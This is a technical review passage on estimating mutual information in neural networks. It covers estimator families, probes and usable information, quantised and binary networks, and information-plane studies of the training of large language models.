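In July 2026 Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics such as MINE and InfoNCE, and diffusion models on data with known mutual information, and found that no family of estimators performed best in every case. The diffusion estimator trains a model to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other, and calculates the mutual information from how much that access changes the model's corrections.

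| Family | Where it did well | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Few dimensions, small samples | Raw images and other data with hundreds of dimensions |
| Critics | Low information, even with 500 samples; compressed images | High information; raw photographs |
| Diffusion models | High information in many dimensions | Small samples, where they overestimate; sharp-edged distributions |

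The diffusion models avoid the critics' logarithmic limit, but they have to learn the full distribution of the data, including parts unrelated to the dependence between the variables. With 64-dimensional variables that shared 185 bits, one version recovered about 144 bits when the variables were Gaussian. It recovered only 72 after an invertible change of scale that made each variable uniform but left the true information unchanged. Abdelaleem and colleagues had found larger errors on their 500-dimensional test, where two versions gave estimates of 131 and 412 bits for a true value of 4.

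The critics had trouble finding the relevant features. On pairs of MNIST digits whose brightness was linked, MINE was off by 3.3 bits when the true value was 7.2. On raw colour photographs the critics failed completely. When a separately trained network first reduced the photographs to 16 numbers, MINE and InfoNCE came within about 0.04 bits of the true value, and even with 512 numbers the error stayed below 0.1 bits. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing first helps even estimators that could in principle learn the compression themselves. This fits the photograph results of Abdelaleem and colleagues, but the earlier warning still applies, because a compressor that isn't trained to keep what the two variables share may discard it.

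Some data are hard for every method. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999, the mutual information is about 9.5 bits, and the result changes substantially if the correlation is off by one millionth, which is roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. In another test, a single very common outcome carries little information and many rare ones carry a lot, so the average depends on the rare outcomes. Even an estimator given the ideal score for every pair would produce unsteady results.

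### What a decoder can extract

Neuroscientists have long used trained models more modestly, by training a decoder to guess the stimulus from a cell's response and testing it on trials it hasn't seen. The guess is computed from the response, so by the data processing inequality it can't carry more information about the stimulus than the response does. If a decoder correctly identifies ten equally common stimuli 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, its guesses carry 1.08 bits about the stimulus, so the response must carry at least that much. The calculation needs only a ten-by-ten table of stimuli and guesses. With 200 trials, the limited-sampling formula gives a bias of 0.29 bits for this table, compared with 8.3 bits for the raw responses of the pair of neurons described earlier.

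A single guess discards the decoder's doubts. If the decoder instead gives a probability q(x|t) to every stimulus, a bound that Barber and Agakov published in 2003, and that Song and Ermon include in their survey, makes use of them:

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + average of log₂ q(x|t).

If a decoder always gives the right stimulus a probability of one half, the lower bound on the mutual information is 3.3 − 1 = 2.3 bits. If it always gives the right stimulus only 1%, the bound is −3.3 bits, which is true but useless. Computing the bound requires H(X), which experimenters know when they choose the stimuli. The entropy of the labels is just as easy to obtain when measuring how much information a network layer carries about them. The decoder is then a classifier trained on the layer's activity, usually called a probe.

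Language researchers use probes to test, for example, whether a layer "encodes" the part of speech of each word. Many preferred simple probes, reasoning that a powerful one might learn the task itself and its success would be wrongly attributed to the layer. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against this preference, saying that the most accurate probe is always best for estimating mutual information because it gives the tightest bound.

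They then noted that, by the data processing inequality, a representation never holds more information about the part of speech than the sentence does, and that it holds exactly as much if different sentences always produce different activations. A later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that transformer language models almost surely have this property, whether their weights are random or trained. A trained model, an untrained model and the plain text therefore carry the same information about grammar. Probes do better on trained models, so they must detect something other than the amount of mutual information.

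Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that captures the difference. The analyst first fixes a family V of permitted decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(Y|T) be the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in V can reach when it predicts Y from T, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without seeing T. The usable information is

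I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible decoder, but the two can differ greatly if V is smaller. For example, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but an eavesdropper without the key can use none of it. Decrypting the message makes all of that information usable without increasing the mutual information.

A small network can do the same. Let the input be two fair coin tosses, a and b, each 0 or 1, and let the label be 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The input determines the label, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. A linear classifier with inputs a and b can get three of the four cases right, but its cross-entropy is lowest when it gives each label a probability of one half in every case, so the usable information is zero. Now add a layer with two ReLU neurons, t₁ = a + b and t₂ = a + b − 1, with negative values set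 to zero.

| a, b | t₁, t₂ | t₁ − 2t₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum t₁ − 2t₂ equals the label, so a linear classifier can now extract the whole bit. Information about the input has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5 because two of the inputs produce the same activations. Mutual information with the label remains 1 bit, but usable information rises because the layer has made the label readable by a linear classifier. Usable information also distinguishes the two networks of Amjad and Geiger, which had equal mutual information although a simple threshold could read the class from only one of them.

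Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues proved that, if the decoders' log-probabilities are bounded, the error is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/√N and a term that depends on how flexible the decoder family is. For linear classifiers on a layer of moderate width, a few thousand labelled examples can be enough. The measure also avoids fixed bins' sensitivity to scale. Dividing every activity in a layer by ten doesn't affect a linear decoder with unrestricted weights, because the decoder can multiply its weights by ten.

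In return, the analyst gives up most of the properties that made mutual information attractive. Usable information is designed to violate the data processing inequality, so it can rise or fall from layer to layer. It is not symmetric, since predicting a label from an image is a different task from predicting an image from a label. It also changes under invertible transformations that the decoders can't undo. Layers can be compared fairly only with the same family of decoders, and even linear decoders are not quite the same family for 20 neurons as for 2,000, because the wider layer gives the decoder a hundred times as many weights to fit.

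The choice of decoder is a measurement assumption, like the choice of bin width, but it is easier to defend because there is often a reason for it. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a linear decoder matches something the network can do in one step, while no part of the network sorts activities into 30 equal bins. The choice can still determine the result. In the coin example, the usable information for linear decoders is zero in the raw input and 1 bit after the layer. For decoders with their own hidden layer, it is 1 bit in both places, so the measurement no longer shows the network's contribution.

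## Networks whose information is finite, 2019 to 2026

Much of the dispute over compression arose from bins and noise that exist only in the analysis, and some networks can be analysed without adding either. If each neuron can take only a few values, a layer has a finite number of states, so its entropy is finite. I(X;T) is also finite if the network itself adds the right kind of randomness, as in the networks with built-in Gaussian noise. Several groups therefore returned to the compression question with networks that round or randomise their own activity. The bin width or noise level is then a property of the network, but this does not remove estimation error, which became the subject of a new disagreement in 2026.

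### Rounding inside the network

In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) trained networks that round every activation to one of 2^k levels, where k is the number of bits per neuron. Engineers use this technique, called quantisation, to make networks small and fast enough for phones. In each epoch, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest activation in a layer, spaces the levels evenly between them, and passes only the rounded values to the next layer. The gradient calculation ignores the rounding.

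Lorenzen and colleagues concede that they could be said to have only moved the rounding from the analysis into the network. But this move means that two activities on the same level are identical to every later layer, so information is actually lost and the data processing inequality holds. In the 2017 network, two activities in the same bin still reached the next layer as different numbers. The levels also follow the range of each layer, so a change of scale alone doesn't change the information. The researcher still chooses k, but too few levels make the network classify worse, whereas the number of bins in the analysis had no effect on how well the network classified.

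They repeated the 2017 task with 50 networks for each activation function and ran all 4,096 patterns through each network. The results for the hidden layers depended on the precision:

| Bits per neuron | Levels | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | Similar to the 2017 result with 30 bins | Similar to the binned result of Saxe and colleagues |
| 8 | 256 | Compression in the last hidden layer, the others almost constant | No compression |
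| 32 | about 4 billion | Very little loss between layers | Very little loss between layers |

At 8 bits, the output layer compressed in both the tanh and ReLU networks. In the last hidden tanh layer, information fell briefly during the fitting phase, before the main compression phase began. In the last hidden ReLU layer, information rose slightly after about 1,800 epochs.

Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the original findings were not artefacts of binning. That is right for the last hidden tanh layer, which did lose information. But the earlier hidden layers did not compress at 8 bits, although nearly every hidden layer had appeared to compress with 30 bins. The ReLU result also weakens Shwartz-Ziv's objection that Saxe and colleagues missed compression because their bins had a fixed width. Here the levels adapted to each layer in each epoch, and the hidden ReLU layers still didn't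 compress.

In an additional experiment on the fitting phase, they trained networks for 1,000 epochs on shuffled labels, which have no relation to the inputs. I(X;T) rose in every layer where they could see a change. The hidden layers' information about the true labels rose with it, because a layer that separates more inputs also separates more inputs with different labels. A rise in both quantities therefore doesn't show that a network is learning the right rule.

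Lorenzen and colleagues trained a ReLU network on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons. It showed a clear fitting phase and, around epoch 1,500, slight compression, but its narrow layers limited its accuracy to about 90%. A network with four layers of ten neurons and a small convolutional network both reached at least about 95% accuracy, but the mutual information measured in their hidden layers stayed at the maximum throughout training, even with 8-bit rounding. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the exactly computed information plane is a limited tool for such networks.

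### Neurons with only two values

Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, had already gone further by studying networks whose weights and hidden activities are all either −1 or 1. Training adjusts a real-valued copy of each weight in small steps, and the binary weight flips when its copy changes sign.

On the 2017 task, with hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 neurons, the layers' information about the input started low and hardly fell, while their information about the label rose. On MNIST, with layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, the hidden layers compressed strongly, but from the start of training rather than in a later phase. Raj and colleagues suggest that images compress more easily because most of their pixels are background.

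The gradients never changed from drift to diffusion as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described. On the 2017 task, the gradients' average and variation stayed at a similar scale throughout, and on MNIST both shrank together. Raj and colleagues also trained one ordinary tanh network on MNIST with shuffled labels. Its gradients became noisy late in training, but it showed no compression phase. Both results agree with Saxe and colleagues' earlier evidence against the diffusion explanation.

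Raj and colleagues also report that the first batch normalisation step lost information about the label, and they call for better normalisation methods. This loss is probably an artefact. In these networks, batch normalisation comes between a neuron's weighted sum and its binary output. It subtracts one number from the sum and divides the result by another. If the same two numbers apply to every input, anyone who knows them can undo the step, so it can't lose information. However, the normalised sums aren't binary, and the analysis sorted values into 30 bins, which can merge sums that were distinct before the rescaling.

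Nguyen and Choi (2019), in *Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied binary neurons that switch on at random, with a probability set by the weighted sum of their inputs. A layer of ten such neurons has only 1,024 states, so Nguyen and Choi could calculate the probability of each state for each of the 4,096 patterns and compute both information values exactly.

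Under ordinary training, information about the input rose at a slowing rate and did not fall. A likely reason is that growing weights make a random neuron more reliable. Suppose one of two equally likely inputs turns a neuron on with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The neuron then carries 0.53 bits about the input. If larger weights move the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, it carries 0.92 bits. In a saturated tanh neuron, the same kind of weight growth lowers the binned information.

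This is weak evidence about well-trained networks, though, because the layers in these networks never reached 0.8 bits of information about the label, even after 100,000 epochs. Nguyen and Choi got more label information by adding terms to the training objective that penalize each layer's information about the input and reward its information about the label.

### Dropout

Few practical networks use random binary neurons or added Gaussian noise, but many use dropout, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a random number during training to prevent overfitting. Usually the number is either 0 or 1, so each neuron has some chance of switching off.

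*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* proves that this version of dropout leaves the information infinite when the inputs are continuous and the activation function, such as tanh, gives the deterministic network infinite information. There is always some chance that all d neurons in the layer stay on, and the layer then passes on the full, infinite information. Not knowing which neurons were off reduces the information by at most d bits, so it remains infinite.

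Gaussian dropout multiplies each activity h by a random number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. The noise then has a standard deviation of σ|h|, and under mild conditions the information is finite. ReLU networks meet these conditions if the inputs and their probability density are both bounded. Because the noise is proportional to the activity, halving every activity in a layer also halves the noise and leaves the information unchanged. The rescaling that Saxe and colleagues used to create apparent compression therefore has no effect here.

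The study estimates H(T) by placing a Gaussian of this width on each recorded activity. H(T|X) is the sum over neurons of the average of log₂(σ|h|√(2πe)). The study applied the method to one layer near the output in each of three networks: two that classify MNIST digits with 97% and 99% accuracy, and ResNet18, an 18-layer network that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 94% accuracy. In all three, information about the input fell clearly during training. Estimates made by binning showed no compression in the same networks.

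The study offers two explanations: the compression may not be geometric, or the bins may have had too few samples. The second is plausible, because with 60,000 images the binned value can't exceed 15.9 bits. But the new estimates also need checking, because they were often orders of magnitude larger than the label information, which can't exceed 3.3 bits for ten classes. The study tested the estimator on artificial data, where its results were close to those of an existing estimator, but nobody knows the true values for the trained layers. Dropout also normally operates only during training, and without its noise the network is deterministic again.

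In another experiment, the training objective included a penalty on I(X;T). With a weak penalty, I(X;T) fell during training in a large network but rose to about the same final level in a network with a quarter as many filters. So the penalty seems to determine a layer's final I(X;T), and the size of the network determines whether the layer reaches it by compression.

### How wide a layer can be

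Even when the information is finite, a list of images may be too short to estimate it. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, first tested the plug-in estimate on artificial data with a known entropy. They drew 1,000 samples of d independent binary values, for d from 1 to 20. The estimate began to fall short of the true entropy at seven or eight values and eventually flattened out near log₂ N, the ceiling familiar from neuroscience. For values that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, direct calculation gives these averages:

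| Binary neurons d | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate from 1,000 samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 14 | 14 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 10.0 |

They then limit a layer's width to about seven binary neurons for 800 samples and ten for 10,000. The limits come from a theorem in Wu and Yang's *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014). For R possible states, the worst-case error of the plug-in estimate is within a constant factor of the best possible only if the number of samples is at least proportional to R²/(log R)².

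The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so it can't give an exact cut-off. For ten neurons, R is 1,024, and the expression comes to about 10,500 with logarithms to base 2 but 22,000 with the natural logarithms that Wu and Yang use. The theorem also doesn't establish that the error is small within the limits.

Miller's formula for the bias, (R − 1)/(2N) nats, is a more direct check. If the layer uses all its states, the estimate is too low by 0.11 bits for seven neurons and 800 samples, and by 0.07 bits for ten neurons and 10,000 samples. The limits are therefore sound for I(X;T), and a little cautious. Twelve neurons with 10,000 samples would give an error of about 0.3 bits, which is tolerable if the curve falls by several bits.

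The limits guard less well against error in the label information, I(T;Y). With ten labels, ten neurons and 10,000 samples, the corresponding formula gives an upward bias of up to 0.66 bits if every label can produce every state. Trained layers concentrate each label on far fewer states, so the error should shrink during training. Early values of I(T;Y) may therefore be too high, which would make the later rise look smaller than it is.

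### What 375 networks did

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks for 3,000 epochs each, with three networks for each of 125 combinations of task, design and setting. The tasks were the 2017 task, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. The fully connected hidden layers had binary activations, but the weights were real numbers. Many of the experiments varied weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training.

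The compression factor is the drop in I(X;T) from its highest value in any epoch to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. If the information peaks at 8 bits and averages 6 over the last 50 epochs, the factor is 25%. Most of the experiments with weight decay had a factor of at least 25%. Stronger weight decay tended to increase the factor on the 2017 task and CIFAR-10, but its effect on the other two was less clear.

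The factor can't be negative, because an average never exceeds the maximum. It is zero only if the information stays at its peak for all of the last 50 epochs, so even random fluctuations around a constant level produce a small positive value. A positive factor also doesn't establish a late compression phase. If the information starts at 9 bits, drops to 5 and climbs back to 8, the factor is 11%, although the information was rising for the second half of that path. Nothnagel and Geiger acknowledge that one number can't capture such differences, and they show three networks that followed different paths:

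- A network on MNIST, with wide early layers and a last hidden layer of ten neurons, compressed within the first hundred epochs. It ended slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that nearly all images had collapsed onto ten patterns, one per digit. Its accuracy was 96.8%.
- In a small network on Fashion-MNIST, the information in the last hidden layer fell for a time and then rose towards that of the layer before it. If the two values become equal, the last layer only relabels the states of the previous one and is redundant. The accuracy was 83%.
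- A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 lost information about the input early in training, faster than it gained information about the label. It reached an accuracy of only 53%.

In all three networks, the information about the input was highest in the first epoch, whereas in the 2017 account it rises before it falls. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the starting weights explain the difference. With small random weights, a tanh neuron's outputs fall into only a few bins. A binary neuron responds only to the sign of its sum, so the same weights give it a nearly random pattern of ones and zeros, which has high entropy. In these networks, the compression factor largely measures how much of that initial entropy disappears.

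### Discarded noise or lost signal

A layer can lose information whether or not the task requires it. Suppose a layer records which of ten equally common digits an image shows and whether the handwriting slants left or right, with both slants equally common for every digit. The layer's information about the image, I(X;T), is then 3.3 + 1 = 4.3 bits. If the layer stops recording the slant, I(X;T) falls to 3.3 bits and the network can still classify every image correctly. I(X;T) also falls to 3.3 bits if the layer keeps the slant but merges the digits into five pairs, but then the network can classify at most half of the images correctly.

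This is why compression and accuracy needn't go together. For each group of networks, Nothnagel and Geiger calculated the rank correlation between the final I(X;T) of a layer and the accuracy on held-out data. It is −1 if the networks with less information are always the more accurate ones, and 1 if they are always the less accurate ones. These are some of the results:

| Task | Networks | Rank correlation |
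|---|---|---|
| 2017 task | Four small layers, varied weight decay | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| MNIST | Wide early layers, varied weight decay | −0.76 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small network, last hidden layer, varied weight decay | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Bottleneck of 2 to 10 neurons | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, varied weight decay | −0.64 |

Of the 19 correlations in the study, 12 are positive and statistically significant, four are negative and significant, and three are not significant. If compression generally improved generalisation, most should have been negative.

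The highest correlation reflects the width of the bottleneck. A bottleneck of two binary neurons has only four states, so the network can recognise at most four of the ten classes. Widening the bottleneck raises both information and accuracy, so the two correlate positively whatever the effect of compression. The other three correlations from networks with bottlenecks of varying width are positive for the same reason. All four show that a network needs enough capacity, which was not in dispute.

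The groups with varied weight decay are more informative, but their results also conflict. In the MNIST network with wide early layers, stronger weight decay raised the information in the last hidden layer and lowered accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger call this surprising and leave it to future work. In the small Fashion-MNIST network, information and accuracy both rose at first, then fell once the weight decay became too strong. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, as one would expect when a network goes from overfitting to underfitting. In such a case, the sign of the correlation depends on which weight-decay settings the experimenter includes, because mild settings cover only the rise in accuracy and strong ones cover mostly the fall.

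### A list of inputs and the distribution behind it

Nothnagel and Geiger also argue that two of the earlier studies had far too few samples. In the networks of Raj and colleagues, a layer of 20 binary neurons has about a million possible states, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. In those of Lorenzen and colleagues, eight neurons with 8 bits each have 2⁶⁴ possible states, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, and by the rule above a reliable estimate would take about 10³⁵ samples. Nothnagel and Geiger add that many of the reported values lie close to log₂ N, as one would expect if the estimates had reached their maximum.

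Whether the objection holds depends on what the inputs stand for. An entropy calculation over a list of N inputs gives the exact answer to one question: if someone picks an input from this list at random, how much does the layer's activity reveal about which one it was? If the list contains every input that can occur, with the right probabilities, there is nothing further to estimate. If it is a sample from a larger population, the same number is only an estimate for that population, and it may be a poor one. The studies differ in the inputs they used:

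| Study | Inputs from the 2017 task | MNIST images |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Choi | All 4,096 | No information plane |
| Raj and colleagues | About 3,277, the training patterns | 60,000 training images |
| Lorenzen and colleagues | All 4,096 | All 70,000 |
| Nothnagel and Geiger | About 819, the validation patterns | 10,000 test images |

On the 2017 task, the objection to Lorenzen and colleagues fails. The 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs and are equally likely, so a layer can take at most 4,096 different states, even if 2⁶⁴ would be possible in principle. Values close to 12 bits therefore show that the layer keeps nearly all the patterns distinct. The true value happens to coincide with the ceiling, and the finding that the hidden ReLU layers don't compress on this task stands.

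Nothnagel and Geiger themselves introduced an avoidable error on this task by using only the validation patterns instead of running all 4,096 patterns through the network. Suppose a layer of ten binary neurons assigns exactly four patterns to each of its 1,024 states. Its entropy is 10 bits, but a random fifth of the patterns gives an estimate of about 9.1 bits. They do acknowledge that the layers with eight and ten neurons are too wide for 800 samples. For Raj and colleagues, who used four-fifths of the patterns, the corresponding error is only about 0.05 bits. They also describe Nguyen and Choi's information values as estimates from random samples, although that study used sampling only in its training objective and calculated the information exactly.

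For MNIST, the objection is largely right. The dataset has 70,000 images, but people can write digits in far more ways than that. A layer that gives each image its own pattern has an entropy of 16.1 bits over the dataset, whatever its entropy over handwritten digits in general. The flat curves of the wider networks show that the layers separate nearly all the images in the dataset. They can't show whether training changed the information about digits in general, because that information could fall a long way and still exceed 16.1 bits. Lorenzen and colleagues say they treat the dataset as the distribution and leave the uncertainty from a finite sample out of their discussion. Their phrase "without measurement errors" is therefore accurate for the 2017 task but too strong for MNIST.

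This problem is less serious for the slight compression they found in the two-neuron layer. That layer has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible states, about as many as there are images. If it used them all equally, the estimate would be about 15.2 bits instead of 16. Two ReLU neurons in a trained network probably use far fewer, which makes the error smaller. The estimate usually falls furthest short when a layer uses the most states, so sampling error would tend to hide compression here, not create it. The same reasoning applies to the strong compression that Raj and colleagues saw on MNIST, where the early values are the doubtful ones. Their use of training images is a separate weakness, because a layer may cluster those images more tightly than new ones, as the results of Wickstrøm and colleagues for a large classifier suggest.

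An analyst can check which situation applies by repeating the calculation on a random half of the images. If every image produces a different pattern, the estimate depends only on the number of images, so it drops by exactly 1 bit, from 13.3 to 12.3 for 10,000 images. For a layer of ten binary neurons that uses all its states equally, the estimate drops by only about 0.07 bits.

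## The claim returns for large language models, 2019 to 2026

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which keep a separate list of activities for each token position. Each layer updates these lists, with each position drawing on others. Researchers who measure information in such models usually let the input X be the token at one position, Y the token that the model has to predict there, and T the activity at that position in one layer. They rarely treat the whole text as X.

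The same token X produces different activations T in different texts, so H(T|X) is no longer zero. But Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that a next-token model's activation almost surely identifies the current token. I(X;T) therefore stays at the token's full entropy throughout training, and a fall in a published curve again depends on how researchers measured the mutual information.

### Clusters in place of bins

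Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, compared three transformers with 512 neurons per layer. One learned to translate, one to predict the next token, and one to restore tokens that the researchers had masked or replaced. With 30 bins per neuron, a layer would have 30⁵¹² cells, so Voita and colleagues instead used k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters, and let T be the cluster an activity belongs to. They took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted the activities into 10,000 clusters.

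In the model that predicts the next token, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one rose. Information about the current token fell much less in the translation model, probably because a translation needs the exact words. In the restoration model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. The data processing inequality rules out such a recovery for a whole layer, but a single position can get the information back from its neighbours.

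These results compare layers of finished models, so they can't show phases of training. Voita and colleagues also warn that estimating from finite samples is difficult, and they checked their conclusions with a different method. By the limited-sampling formula, the upward bias is at most about 1.4 bits, out of a possible 10, if every token can fall in every cluster. The bias is smaller when each token falls in only a few clusters, and it grows as tokens spread out and become harder to tell apart. Sampling error would therefore make the fall in the next-token model look smaller than it is.

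### Soft bins on a sphere

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, wanted to follow much larger models through training. Their largest has 64 layers of 5,120 neurons and about 150 saved checkpoints, so k-means would have to run 9,600 times for that model alone. They used a cheaper estimator that Conklin (2025) had introduced in a thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings*. It works as follows:

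1. Scale each activity vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw 100 random directions and calculate the cosine of the angle between the vector and each of them.
3. Divide the cosines by a small number, the temperature ε, to get 100 scores. Then apply a softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The result is 100 positive shares that add up to 1.
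4. Average the shares over all positions in all texts. The entropy of the 100 averages is H(T).
5. Do the same for the occurrences of each token separately, and average these entropies by how common the tokens are. This gives H(T|X), and H(T) − H(T|X) is the estimate of I(X;T).

Grouping the positions by the next token instead gives I(T;Y). Conklin and colleagues average the values over all layers and divide them by log 100, so a reported value of 1 would equal 6.6 bits.

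The temperature plays the part of the bin width. Cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so they shrink as layers get wider, and a fixed temperature would blur wide layers more than narrow ones. Conklin and colleagues therefore set it to approximately

ε = 1/√(2d ln 100).

For d = 4,096, ε is about 0.005. The cosines have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016, so dividing them by ε gives scores with a standard deviation of about 3. This is the same for every width d, because (1/√d) × √(2d ln 100) = √(2 ln 100) = 3.03. By a rough calculation, the closest of the 100 directions then gets a little under half of a vector's weight on average, and the entropy of a single vector's shares is just under 3 bits.

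The thesis had used a fixed temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, scores for whole layers have a standard deviation of 8.8 in a model with 128 neurons per layer and 1.4 in one with 5,120, so the new rule makes comparisons between models much fairer.

Conklin and colleagues write that the estimator converges to the true entropy of a distribution. The evidence in Conklin's thesis is narrower. It comes from Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, while the layers in the later study are many times wider. On those distributions, soft binning was more accurate than separate bins for each neuron and slightly less accurate than clustering. Conklin notes that mixtures of Gaussians would resemble real activity more closely, but their entropy has no exact formula to check the estimates against.

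### Expansion, compression and several exceptions

The main experiment used OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Conklin and colleagues took 10,000 samples of at most 512 tokens each from C4, a broad crawl of the web, and ran them through checkpoints of the models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

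In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token rose at first, then held steady while information about the current token fell. The change came roughly when the model's prediction error began to level off, as in the 2017 account. The 32-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern of expansion and then compression. The 1-billion-parameter model expanded in the same way, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the line the study uses as the bottleneck bound.

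The study also includes two other families with public checkpoints, SmolLM2 and Pythia. The table shows what happened after the first expansion.

| Model | Parameters | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 7 and 32 billion | Compression towards the line |
| OLMo2 | 1 billion | Oscillation and slow drift away from the line |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | Some compression, but no approach to the line |
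| Pythia | 1.4 billion | Compression |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | Still expanding late in training |

Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough parameters for the amount of data it has to compress, and that the larger Pythia model had too little training. The token counts are consistent with this. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 43 per parameter for the larger one and 214 for the smaller. The small OLMo2 model had 4,000 per parameter and the SmolLM2 model about 6,500. Compression would then require neither too little nor too much text per parameter. But this explanation came after the results, and it gives one reason for the models with too much text and another for the one with too little. It would be more convincing if it could predict how a new model would develop during training.

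The thesis had already found, with the earlier settings, that overall entropy fell late in training in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters but not in BERT, which learns to fill in masked words. So the study's statement that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress doesn't hold for Pythia, where two small models compressed and a large one did not.

In a companion post, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes a language model as trillions of tokens squeezed into billions of weights, and says that the paper is the first to show quantitatively that pre-training compresses in this way. But the paper measures a different kind of compression, based on how much information the model's activations carry about the token it is currently reading. A model's weights can hold far less information than its training data even if its activations identify every new input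 exactly.

### What a fall in soft-binned information can mean

The highest value for input information among the finished models was 0.15, or about 1 bit, a small fraction of the information needed to identify a token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The estimator couldn't measure much more, because a single vector already spreads over the 100 directions with an entropy of just under 3 bits. Even a label that completely determined the activity would get a value just under 4 bits.

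The estimator measures, at a coarse resolution, how much of the variation in direction goes with the identity of the token. This amount can change without any loss of information. The following example is not from the paper, but it follows from the formula. Suppose many inputs produce activity vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and each input has its own label. The estimate is just under 4 bits. Now add the same vector, of length 3 and at right angles to the rest, to every activity vector. The distances between the vectors don't change, and anyone who knows the added vector can subtract it. But the vectors now point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9 between any two. The scores that distinguish the inputs shrink by a factor of √10, and the estimate falls below 0.7 bits.

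A shared component that grows during training would therefore look like compression. It would usually also lower the information about the next token, so it can't easily explain the single-token results for the 7-billion-parameter model, where only the information about the input fell. It could more easily explain the results with longer contexts, where both fell.

Because the estimate discards vector length, doubling every activity in a layer leaves it unchanged. It therefore avoids the errors that changes of scale caused with fixed bins in ReLU networks, but it misses anything a model stores in the length. Conklin and colleagues reply that cosines are standard in language research and that, according to some earlier work, the length mostly reflects how frequent a word is. However, knowing a token's frequency also helps identify the token, so the discarded length would still contain relevant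 information.

### Rare tokens and a ratio near 1

With 10,000 samples of up to 512 tokens, the study has at most about 5 million positions. Common tokens occur thousands of times, but one with a frequency of one in a million occurs about five times. If a token occurs only once, the estimate of H(T|X) is the entropy of a single vector's shares. This is far too low, so the estimated information is too high, for the same reason as in neuroscience.

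The error is easy to estimate for activity that is unrelated to the tokens and points in all directions equally. In that case, a token that occurs once appears to carry nearly 4 bits, and one that occurs 100 times still appears to carry about 0.2 bits. These errors are large compared with a reported total of at most 1 bit. But the average weights tokens by frequency, so common tokens dominate it, and the error for single tokens is probably moderate.

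The problem is more serious for longer contexts. Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis with X as the last two, three or four tokens and Y as the same number of following tokens, and found that models come closer to the bound as the context gets longer. They measured closeness by the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call "optimality". A ratio of 1 means that a model reaches the bound.

Sparse data alone can make this ratio 1. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurs only once, each label, whether it stands for the preceding or the following tokens, belongs to a single activity vector. H(T|X) and H(T|Y) then both equal the average entropy of a single vector's shares, so the two information values are equal. The ratio is therefore 1 for any model, including one with random activity.

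Even when the same error is only partial, it pulls the ratio towards 1. Nearly every token in a text serves once as the current token and once as the next one, so the input and output labels include similar shares of rare ones. If the true values were 0.6 bits for the input and 0.2 bits for the output, the ratio would be 0.33. Adding an error of 0.4 bits to both would raise it to 0.6.

Conklin and colleagues explain the high ratios differently. Inputs and targets come from the same text, and over longer stretches the two become hard to tell apart statistically, so a model can't easily compress one without the other. That may well be right. If so, part of the high ratio is a property of text, and comparing language models with image classifiers, whose inputs and labels are quite different things, would be misleading. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for four tokens are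 noisy and that some appear to cross the bound. They consider the estimates for up to three tokens reliable because these begin to settle by 5,000 samples. But the neuroscientists found that an estimate can look settled even when its bias is large.

### A line in place of the bottleneck curve

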